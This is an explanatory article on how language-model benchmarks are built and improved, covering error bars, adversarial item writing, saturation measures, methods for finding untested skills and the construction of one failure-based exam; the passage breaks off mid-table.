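# How benchmark failures guide the writing of harder test questions for language models

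## What a benchmark is and how failures feed back into it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

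An item is one question or task together with its marking rule, and the answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 16,000 items in 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so the key is a single letter and a short program can do the marking, as Wolfe explains in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. Free-text answers need a looser marking rule, such as a list of criteria that a person or a second language model applies. The test set is the set of items on which researchers score models. Developers try to keep these items out of the training data, because a model that has already seen them can score well by recall. The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right.

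An evaluation suite is a maintained collection of such tests that a developer or research group runs on each new model. BIG-Bench, a large suite, combined 204 tasks from more than 400 authors under a common programming interface.

### Why a score carries an error

Nobody cares about the particular 400 questions in a test. They matter as a sample of all the questions that somebody might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit: suppose that the items came at random from a much larger, unseen pool, and ask how far the score on the sample is likely to lie from the score on the pool. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n independent items is

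√(s(1 − s)/n).

If a model answers 80% of 400 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many items.

A second model scores 83% on the same test. Both models answered the same questions and will tend to do badly on the same ones, so comparing their scores item by item removes some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the three-point gap still has an interval from roughly −1 to +7, so this result does not establish that the second model is better. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Only 16% of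 the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often are not. When several questions are about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may answer all of them wrongly. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test of this kind, and found a true standard error about three times the naive one. Similarly, when a writer turns one observed failure into twenty variants, they count as rather fewer than twenty independent items.

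### The cycle, followed through one item

Researchers use failures to improve a test in six steps. They observe failures, form a hypothesis about what the test misses, write new items, check them against models and people, add the items that pass to the test, and score the models again. The example that follows, including its numbers, is invented.

A team maintains a test of 400 items, each a short notice followed by a question about it. The strongest model answers 388 correctly, or 97%. But parents who use an assistant built on this model to read their school messages keep arriving at the wrong time. As a first step, the team collects thirty complaints and notices that most involve a message that gave a time and changed it further down.

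This suggests the hypothesis that the notices in the test may state each fact only once, so a model that reports the first time it finds gets full marks. The team can check the wording of the notices without running a model. It searches all 400 and finds two in which a later sentence revises an earlier one. The team needs new items to test whether models fail on such notices.

A writer drafts a test question based on this passage: "The coach leaves school at 8:15 on Friday. Please pack a lunch and a raincoat. Because of roadworks we will set off twenty minutes early." The question is when the coach leaves, and the correct answer is 7:55.

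In the fourth step, the team tests the item on models and on people. It keeps three models for checking, including the strongest one, and two of them answer 8:15. Of five people who had no part in writing the item, four answer 7:55, and the fifth asks whether 8:15 already allows for the roadworks. That question is fair, so the writer changes the ending to "twenty minutes earlier than the time above" and runs the models again, because an edited item is a new item. One of the two models that had answered 8:15 now gets it right. The other still answers 8:15, so the item stays.

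Sixty notices of this kind pass the human check. The team drops the twenty that all three models answer correctly and adds the remaining forty to the test, which now has 440 items. On the last step, the strongest model gets ten of the forty right, for a total of 398 out of 440, so its score falls from 97% to 90.5% even though the model hasn't changed.

Then the developers work on the weakness, users find another one, and the team starts again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) developed a real test in much the same way, starting from model errors that people had shared on social media.

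### Three practices that look similar

Automatic perturbation starts from existing items. A program adds typos, swaps words, rephrases the question or inserts a distracting sentence, and the researcher checks whether the model's answer changes. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, formally defines an item's perturbations as the edited versions that lie within some distance of the original and keep its meaning. A model is robust on the item if it answers all of them correctly. This method produces many questions with little effort, but they all stay close to the questions already in the test. Adding typos to the old 400 notices, for example, would never have produced a revised departure time. Keeping the meaning intact is also difficult. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, tried a paraphrasing network on paragraph-long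 trivia questions and got valid paraphrases 3% of the time.

Red-teaming means probing a system for failures, in practice mostly for harmful or forbidden output. A red-teamer can stop after finding one prompt that works, but a test item also needs a known right answer and a place in a plan of what the test should cover. Stanford AIMS Lab compares unplanned red-teaming to examining a student with whatever questions come to mind, which is useful for discovering kinds of failure but not for measuring how common they are. The usual statistic, a "success rate" over many attempts, is also easy to misread because it differs from the share of items failed. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. What red-teamers find can still serve as the first step of the cycle.

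Adding more items of the same kind is the change most easily mistaken for progress. It does make scores more precise, which some tests need. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, while a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. But another 4,000 notices that state each time once would only have made the 97% figure more precise, and would not have stopped the parents from being late.

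### Where the practice came from

Organised attempts to break language systems go back at least to Build It Break It, a shared task (a competition on common data) described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017). It had three phases. First, "builders" made systems, chiefly for deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. Next, "breakers" looked at the systems' output on some development data and wrote minimal pairs, each made up of a sentence from the supplied reviews and a slightly altered copy, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!". Finally, the builders ran their systems on the pairs. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, since only then does the small difference point to a cause. Each of the six sentiment systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. The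 two breaker teams that relied on linguistic strategies scored 31 and 29 on the organisers' scale, while the two that generated their pairs by machine scored 19 and 7. This is some evidence in favour of human writers, though it comes from only four teams. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside check next time, which is the human half of the fourth step.

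The breakers had worked from saved output, but a year later Wallace and colleagues gave question writers a live model, so that an author could watch its guesses change while typing. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) repeated this kind of writing in rounds, against stronger models each time, and *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) provided a public platform for it. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this live method from filtering, in which the model only sorts items that already exist. Filtering with the strongest available models is now routine for expert-level tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, sent human reviewers the roughly 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and published 2,500. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level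 mathematics questions, accepting a question only if at most three of five leading models solved it. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 of the 100 in a single run. In September a newer model solved 91, but it had web search and code execution, which the May runs lacked.

### The construct, and why the items are no longer a random sample

A benchmark's construct is the ability or tendency its makers want to measure, such as reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that users really care about whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a given mathematics benchmark. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence about the construct. Only about half of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues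 came with any argument for their construct validity.

Choosing items because models fail them changes what the score measures. The error formula assumes random draws from the pool of possible questions. Benchmarks rarely meet that assumption (only 17% of those reviewed used random sampling even in part), but selecting by failure predictably lowers the score. In the invented example, the strongest model got ten of the forty new items right, or 25%. It had also answered the twenty discarded notices correctly, so its accuracy on all the revised notices the team wrote was 30 out of 60, or 50%. If one school notice in a hundred revises a time, the model's accuracy on notices as they arrive is about 96.5%, not the 90.5% it scored on the test. The standard error of the new score is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval stays well below 96.5%. That interval applies to a pool of notices with the same mixture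 as the test, which no school sends. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on their exam are "partially by design".

Bowman and Dahl add that a filter can remove every item that tests a skill the checking model already has, even when the task depends on that skill. It can also reward a new model for being different from the checking model rather than better. If the new model would fail on the twenty discarded notices, its score doesn't drop, because those notices are no longer in the test. They conclude that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

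This seems to be a good argument against reading such a score as an estimate of everyday accuracy, but a weaker one against writing the items. Ettinger and colleagues had started from the opposite worry, that random sampling makes anything rare enough look unimportant. In the example, 400 notices drawn at random would contain about four with a revised time, too few to reveal much. Bowman and Dahl themselves allow for periodic adversarial contests alongside an ordinary benchmark. The team could similarly report the forty items separately from the 400.

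Even then, the team has to check that the failures come from the skill it means to test. Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis for this, and the coach item shows why, since it requires subtraction as well as careful reading. A paired item like those in Build It Break It would help: "The school bell rings at 8:15 on Friday. The coach leaves twenty minutes before the bell." The answer is again 7:55 and requires the same subtraction, but no information is revised. A model that gets this item right and the original wrong has trouble with revised information. If it gets both wrong, it may just be bad at clock arithmetic, in which case its errors do not support the team's hypothesis.

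## When a benchmark stops separating models

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when they can no longer use its scores to tell which of the best models is better. For a long time the term had no agreed definition. Some people used it to mean that models had reached human scores, and others only that scores had levelled off. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be noise and are also near the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that models can reach in practice. That ceiling may be below 100%, for instance because some answer keys are wrong.

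A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated. Suppose the five best models all score about 40% on a set of proofs. They clearly haven't mastered proofs, but they may share a weakness that the next generation lacks, or the marking may be too noisy to reveal a real difference. In either case, the benchmark could start separating models again without anyone changing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two states are hard to tell apart in practice, because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their noise or their ceiling.

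Meta AI (2020) recalled that models reached human level on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, less than a year after its release in early 2018, and soon did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. A test can still separate models after they reach human level. If people average 87%, for example, one model can score 90% and another 96%.

Saturation also does not establish that models have mastered the task. In the invented example of the school notices, the strongest model scored 97%. If four other models had matched it, the test would have been saturated, but parents would still have missed the coach. Similar scores near the ceiling are good evidence of mastery only when the test items cover the task. Leaderboard scores cannot show whether they do, which is a question of construct validity.

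### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the five best scores on a leaderboard, s₁ down to s₅, and estimate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m), where m = n^α.

This is the usual formula for the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, except that an effective size m replaces the number of items n. The exponent α is 0.5 by default, so m is the square root of n. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. On the paper's scale, an index of 0.9 or more is very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 is high, 0.3 to 0.7 is moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 is low, and anything less is very low.

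On a benchmark of 2,500 items, the best model might score 92% and the fifth 89%. With α = 0.5, the effective size is 50 and the standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.0979)/50) = 0.059. The three-point gap is then about half a standard error (R = 0.51), which gives an index of 0.77, or high saturation. Changing only α, to 1, makes all 2,500 items count. The standard error falls to 0.0083, R rises to 3.6, and the index drops to about 0.000002, or very low saturation.

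So the result depends heavily on a setting that nobody measured. α was set to 0.5 because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Some discount for related items is fair, but Miller's correction on DROP raised the standard error only about threefold. With α = 0.5, 2,500 items are treated as 50, which raises the standard error sevenfold whether or not the items are related.

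The index seems reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how crowded the top of the leaderboard is, but unreliable for declaring any one of them saturated. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same bin. Setting α to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23.3% staying in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, with 48.3% staying. Most benchmarks that changed bins reportedly moved to a neighbouring one.

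Five of their cases show how much this matters. The last column of the table gives the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models in ordinary standard errors (α = 1). A gap below 1.96 could be noise at the usual 95% level.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index (α = 0.5) | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
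| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

The top five scores on LiveBench and MATH-500 are too close to separate the models. LiveCodeBench has the same index as the worked example, and ordinary statistics would again accept the gap as real. The bins also fit poorly with the paper's own criterion, which treats two scores as alike when they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. With α = 0.5, the top five scores would count as alike on every benchmark with an index above about 0.02, including Humanity's Last Exam, which the paper describes as having strong discriminative power.

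LiveBench is the clearest case of stagnation, since its best models had reached only about 79%. The index does not separate stagnation from saturation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the index from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to seven writing benchmarks. This use is questionable because the index's error formula suits averages over a fixed set of marked items. Writing is also often scored by a judge, and Akhtar and colleagues advise estimating uncertainty separately in that case.

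### What sixty benchmarks have in common

To find out how common saturation is and what is associated with it, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with usable leaderboards and added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60. Of these, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 that reached 0.9. They summarize the 29 as "nearly half" of the benchmarks, a result that holds for α = 0.5.

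Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that considered nine properties together. Test size did too, and larger tests were less saturated.

Part of the size effect comes from the formula itself, which includes n and so gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. With 10,000 items instead of 2,500, the scores of 92% and 89% in the worked example would give an index of 0.59 rather than 0.77. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but with nine properties and only 60 benchmarks, a close fit is weak evidence that the same pattern would hold for other benchmarks.

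The authors attribute the age effect to exposure, with developers optimising against a fixed target until their scores converge, but add that they cannot establish the cause from their data. People also wrote the older tests for weaker models, and the improvement in models since then would produce the same pattern. Once the authors took age into account, a benchmark's citations were no longer significantly associated with its saturation, so popularity does not seem to add much.

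Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference to saturation, and the paper rejects the hypothesis that it helps. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four are saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying saturation rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so a sample this small could miss a large benefit.

There is still a theoretical reason to expect only limited protection from secrecy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook that defines perturbations, distinguishes a test's items from the process that generates them. A developer who never sees an item can still train on questions of the same kind. Drawing fresh items from the same process doesn't prevent this, and each batch organisers publish gives developers a better idea of what to expect. A private or refreshed test stops a model from recalling particular answers,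 but offers less protection against specialisation.

Other features that were supposed to prevent saturation did not clearly help. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only tests, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to help. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and the authors cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as tests that had lasted. However, the two groups differed significantly in age, and the authors call age a remaining confounder. The study also can't show whether experts write sounder questions or just harder ones that leave more room for improvement at the start, which matters to anyone deciding whether to hire experts.

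### Whether adversarial tests last longer

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial collection, in which people keep adding items that current models fail, also protects a benchmark from saturation. Their argument for this is qualitative. They cite Dynabench, BIG-Bench and HELM (a framework that scores models on several measures at once) as designs that resist saturation, but none of the three is among the 60 benchmarks they studied. They excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked adequate leaderboard data. The sample does include tests built against models, such as *Adversarial NLI* and Humanity's Last Exam, but the annotation scheme has no field for this property, so the study does not compare adversarial tests with ordinary ones.

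*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) warns of the opposite, that adversarially filtered datasets may "saturate faster than static datasets", citing *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs. Its makers kept only those that one image classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues compared 204 classifiers on this and other test sets. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance (0.5%, with 200 possible labels) on ImageNet-A. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets collected without such a filter, scores fell less at first, but better models regained accuracy slowly.

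SWAG, a test of commonsense inference, was filtered to be hard for the models of 2018. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. SWAG's successor, HellaSwag, used stronger models as the filter.

This supports a narrower claim than the one it was later cited for. Taori and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy rose as models improved, but not how long the best models remained distinguishable, and they had only one image set and one language test. They conclude that filtering can create a test that is hard only for a particular class of existing models.

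Both claims may be right, because they concern different practices. Filtering questions only once ties the test to the weaknesses models had at the time, and a model without those weaknesses can score well above the rest. Dynabench, by contrast, was designed to let people keep writing questions against newer models. Neither source tests whether this keeps the leading models' scores apart for longer.

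### Whether saturation calls for harder items

Arithmetic supports adding harder items to a saturated benchmark. When models score around 99%, there is hardly any room for one to beat another. The best and fifth-best models on MATH-500 scored 99.2% and 98.2%. A test would need about 1,000 items, twice as many as MATH-500 has, to put that gap outside the 95% margin of error. If two models scored 55% and 45% on a harder test, about 190 items would be enough. In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, which takes up an argument he made earlier with Dahl, Bowman also accepts smaller test sets as long as they are hard and carefully made.

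Harder items don't always separate models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used strong models to filter two language-inference tests. All the models they evaluated then scored lower, between about 35% and 45%, and their order was unstable, which made the comparison less reliable.

Bowman goes further, arguing that making a test harder is distinct from making it more representative of the ability in question. Low scores make a test built from failures look sound even if it covers the task badly. He instead proposes deciding which phenomena matter, hiring careful people to write a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. He accepts that adversarial work can help identify those phenomena.

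The right response to a saturated benchmark depends on why the scores have converged. If models have mastered the task, maintainers can retire the benchmark. Developers already seem to be dropping such benchmarks without announcing it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores, but cautions that a developer may also omit a benchmark for reasons of cost or strategy. The Indian models in that assessment show their strongest results on the same two benchmarks. A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models may still be useful for evaluating others.

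If noise is the problem, the usual remedy is to add more items of the same kind, but this can take far more items than a benchmark has. LiveBench had 1,000 items, and detecting a gap of 1.1 points at a score of 79% would take nearly 11,000. Harder questions would not obviously help either, since the best models already failed about a fifth of the existing ones. The leading models may have been equally good at what LiveBench tests, in which case a tie is the correct result.

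Removing easy items is another response, and it takes less work. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) drops items that are easy, contaminated (present in training data) or nearly identical to others. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this removed 68.92% of the items, leaving 1,097 of 3,530. Filtering saves computing time and spreads the scores out, but the wider spread does little to distinguish the models. Suppose every leading model answers the same 400 MATH-500 items correctly. Without those items, the best model's score changes from 496 out of 500 to 96 out of 100, and the fifth model's from 491 to 91. The gap grows from one percentage point to five, but it is still a difference of five correct answers. Measured in ordinary standard errors, the gap barely changes, from 1.40 to 1.44, although the saturation index falls from 0.92 to 0.81.

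Faulty questions need to be fixed, because writing harder ones leaves the errors in place. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and good models will cluster just below that score. Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of their 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including wrong labels and contamination. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which some tests reject correct solutions. Benchmarks with known problems were more saturated than the rest, but they were also nearly two years older on average, so people had had longer to find problems in them.

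Maintainers can often tell these cases apart by reading the items that the top models still miss. If the misses change from one run to the next, noise is a likely cause. If all the leading models give the same "wrong" answer, maintainers should recheck the answer key before treating the miss as a shared weakness. When few misses remain and the keys are sound, rereading the items will reveal little more, and maintainers have to ask which parts of the task the items leave out.

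## Finding what a benchmark fails to test

A blind spot is a kind of input or behaviour that matters for what a benchmark claims to measure but that the benchmark does not adequately test. It differs from a weakness, which is something a model does badly, and either can exist without the other. In the invented test of school notices, only two of the 400 notices revised an earlier time. That would be a blind spot even if every model read revised times perfectly, because with so few examples nobody could confirm this or notice if a later model got worse. The twelve notices that the strongest model got wrong, however, point to weaknesses that the test already covers.

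The team in that example found the gap in its benchmark through a model's weakness, because a parent's complaint is easier to spot than a type of notice missing from it. But complaints reveal only the gaps where current models fail. Other methods start from the benchmark's items, and some of them don't require a failing model.

### Taking away part of the question

The team could find its gap by searching the wording of the notices. Some gaps are harder to see because the questions seem to require a skill, but a model can answer them without it. One check is to delete a part of the question that a solver should need and see whether a model can still predict the answer.

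In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether a classifier could answer questions from SNLI after seeing only part of each one. In SNLI, a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, one of each kind for each photo caption they saw. The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar test with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against 35% for guessing.

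The workers' wording contained clues to the correct answer. They often used a negation such as "nobody" to contradict a caption. They added a purpose or an adjective when writing something that only might be true, which also made the sentence longer. They replaced specific words with general ones when the sentence had to be true, much as the example in their instructions had turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". The word "cat" also suggested a contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs.

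A high score for the classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into items the classifier got right and items it got wrong, and ran three strong inference models on both parts. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They conclude that people had overestimated these models, which seems right. But 72.7% understates how well the model would do without clues. The classifier failed on those items because the clues pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that relies on clues even a little does worse on them than on items with no clues.

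Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem either. If the maintainers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

Some shortcuts use the whole question, so hiding half of it will not reveal them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed three such shortcuts that an inference model might have learned, and wrote a test, HANS, full of examples where they fail. The first is to accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, which fails when the premise is "The driver thanked the teacher" and the hypothesis is "The teacher thanked the driver". The second is to accept any unbroken stretch of the premise, which fails on "The parents near the coach waved" because it contains "the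 coach waved". The third is to accept any complete clause in the premise, which fails on "If the coach is late, the children will wait" because the sentence does not imply that the coach is late. Models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, which was then among the best. MultiNLI had not revealed this weakness, since a model could do well on it while following such crude rules.

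These results concern models that had trained on examples from the same crowd workers and could have learned their habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the check on inference items written by language models and found that classifiers could again predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's items also did better on other models' items than on SNLI, which may mean that language models share writing habits. A team that replaces its human writers with a model therefore still needs to run the check.

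### Editing items by hand or by template

Another way to reveal a shortcut is to edit an item so that the shortcut and the task lead to different answers. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), people who knew a dataset well edited its test items by hand, changing as little as possible and usually changing the right answer. An item and its edited copies make up a contrast set. In the notice about the coach, for example, an editor could replace "twenty minutes earlier" with "twenty minutes later", which changes the answer from 7:55 to 8:35. If every revised notice in the original test makes a time earlier, a model that always subtracts gets full marks on that test but fails on the edited copy. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. An edit can be worth keeping even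 if no model fails on it, so the method can also cover things the benchmark missed that all current models handle correctly.

Other edits should not change how hard an item is. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by turning items from GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, into templates whose names and numbers a program can change. New numbers change the answer but not the reasoning, so a model that has learned to reason should score the same. Models from 2024 scored lower when only the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause cut some scores by up to 65%.

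The strongest models of late 2026 seem to handle such changes much better. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for Humanity's First Exam, then made variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering a picture's layout. For each of the top twelve models, the share of questions answered correctly four times in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. However, the originals were also new, so the models had no familiar wording to rely on in either version. Familiar wording can still mislead models when a question exploits it. In 8% of the wrong answers to the exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise.

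### Listing skills in advance and sorting errors afterwards

Editing produces items close to those a test already has. To find kinds of item that it lacks, a team needs some picture of the whole task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a method called CheckList, which lays out the task as a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are types of test: simple items with a definite answer, edits that should leave the output alone, and edits that should push it in a known direction. A team fills in the cells, using templates to produce many items at once, and an empty cell marks something the test may be missing. In one experiment, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The grid can only contain abilities that somebody thought of, so a team that had never heard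 from the parents might well have left out revised times.

EvalTree, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, works in the other direction, from existing items to skills. A language model writes a short description of the skill each item needs, and a program groups similar descriptions into a tree, with broad skills at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. The program then looks for branches where the model under test scores poorly. When the researchers used these weak branches to choose extra training data to collect, the model improved more than it did with data chosen in other ways.

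This method finds skills that a model is weak at, but it can't find skills that the benchmark doesn't test, because a skill with no items has no branch. A branch with very few items does suggest thin coverage, but its score can mislead. Suppose that a test of 400 items divides into 40 skills with ten items each, and that a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly. The chance of seven or fewer correct answers on any one skill is about 7%, so about three of the 40 skills will look like weaknesses through luck alone. Someone has to write new items for a low-scoring skill and see whether the low score persists before concluding that the model is bad at it.

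### Building Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, combines several of these methods. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by newly released models. The mistakes fell into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The team built a pilot set of 500 prompts from these mistakes, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The team found in the pilot that the five areas were too broad, because one prompt often required several skills and a wrong answer did not show which one had failed. They then labelled and clustered the prompts more finely and identified 23 skills, each meant to be tested separately, such as counting objects or tracking something as it moves.

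For the exam itself, the team wrote new questions, which it calls seeds. One item from the published part of the exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. At least one of five panel models had to answer a seed wrongly at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to approve each seed on three "virality" criteria. The task and the mistake had to be easy to explain (simplicity), people had to be able to solve the task with common sense or their eyes, without expertise (relatability), and the mistake had to look absurd from a model with such impressive abilities elsewhere (shock value). 321 seeds met these conditions.

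The team next wrote four variants of each seed, each of which at least one of seven models had to answer incorrectly. This proved impossible for six seeds, leaving 315 families of five prompts. Four people then attempted every seed without tools, and the team dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved. An audit removed another 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or variants that had changed the task. Finally, the team dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, choosing the one flagged in the audit or, if there was none, a redundant variant that was easy for models. The finished exam has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

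### How easy an item can be and still get in

Five models try each seed four times, and one wrong answer out of the twenty is enough to admit it. If each model has a 95% chance of solving a particular seed on each try, the chance that all twenty answers are right is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the seed passes this part of the filter 64% of the time. It still passes 18% of the time if the chance per try is 99%, and about 2% of the time if it is 99.9%. Treating the answers as independent is fairly safe here, because the 95% is the chance for that one seed and every answer is a fresh attempt.

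So the rule can admit questions that all the panel models nearly always get right. It is even looser for variants, because seven models attempt each one four times. If every model solves a variant 99% of the time, at least one of the 28 answers will be wrong about a quarter of the time, and a writer who keeps redrafting such variants will need about four drafts on average to get one admitted. The error that admitted it would then provide very little information about the models.

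Most of the items seem to be harder than that in practice. Kelly and colleagues later ran four of the five panel models on the finished exam, and their average accuracy per answer ranged from 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.5% for GPT-5.5. Being on the panel may have lowered these scores somewhat. One-in-twenty slips may account for some items, but not for scores this low.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

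Most benchmarks report how often a model's single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often a model is right every time, so they collected six answers to each prompt and computed two further scores. If c of n answers are right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. With five right answers out of six, pass@4 is 100%, because any four answers must include a right one. But pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because ten of the fifteen possible draws include the wrong answer.

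The exam's main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers each of the four prompts in a family correctly four times out of four. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values. A model gives 24 answers per family, and one wrong answer lowers its score on that family from 100% to 33%, even though 96% of its answers are right.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get sixteen in a row right 61% of the time (0.97^16). The measured average for these five models is 85.8%, so their errors must be clustered in fewer families than independent errors would be.

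Failures could cluster in two ways. A model might fail the same prompt repeatedly, or it might fail all four prompts of a family because it lacks the skill they share. We can tell these apart using the scores from Kelly and colleagues. The middle columns of the table show what family pass^4 would be if all sixteen answers were independent, and if answers to the same prompt could be correlated but the four prompts were still independent.

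| Model | Single answers right | All sixteen answers independent | Only the four prompts independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
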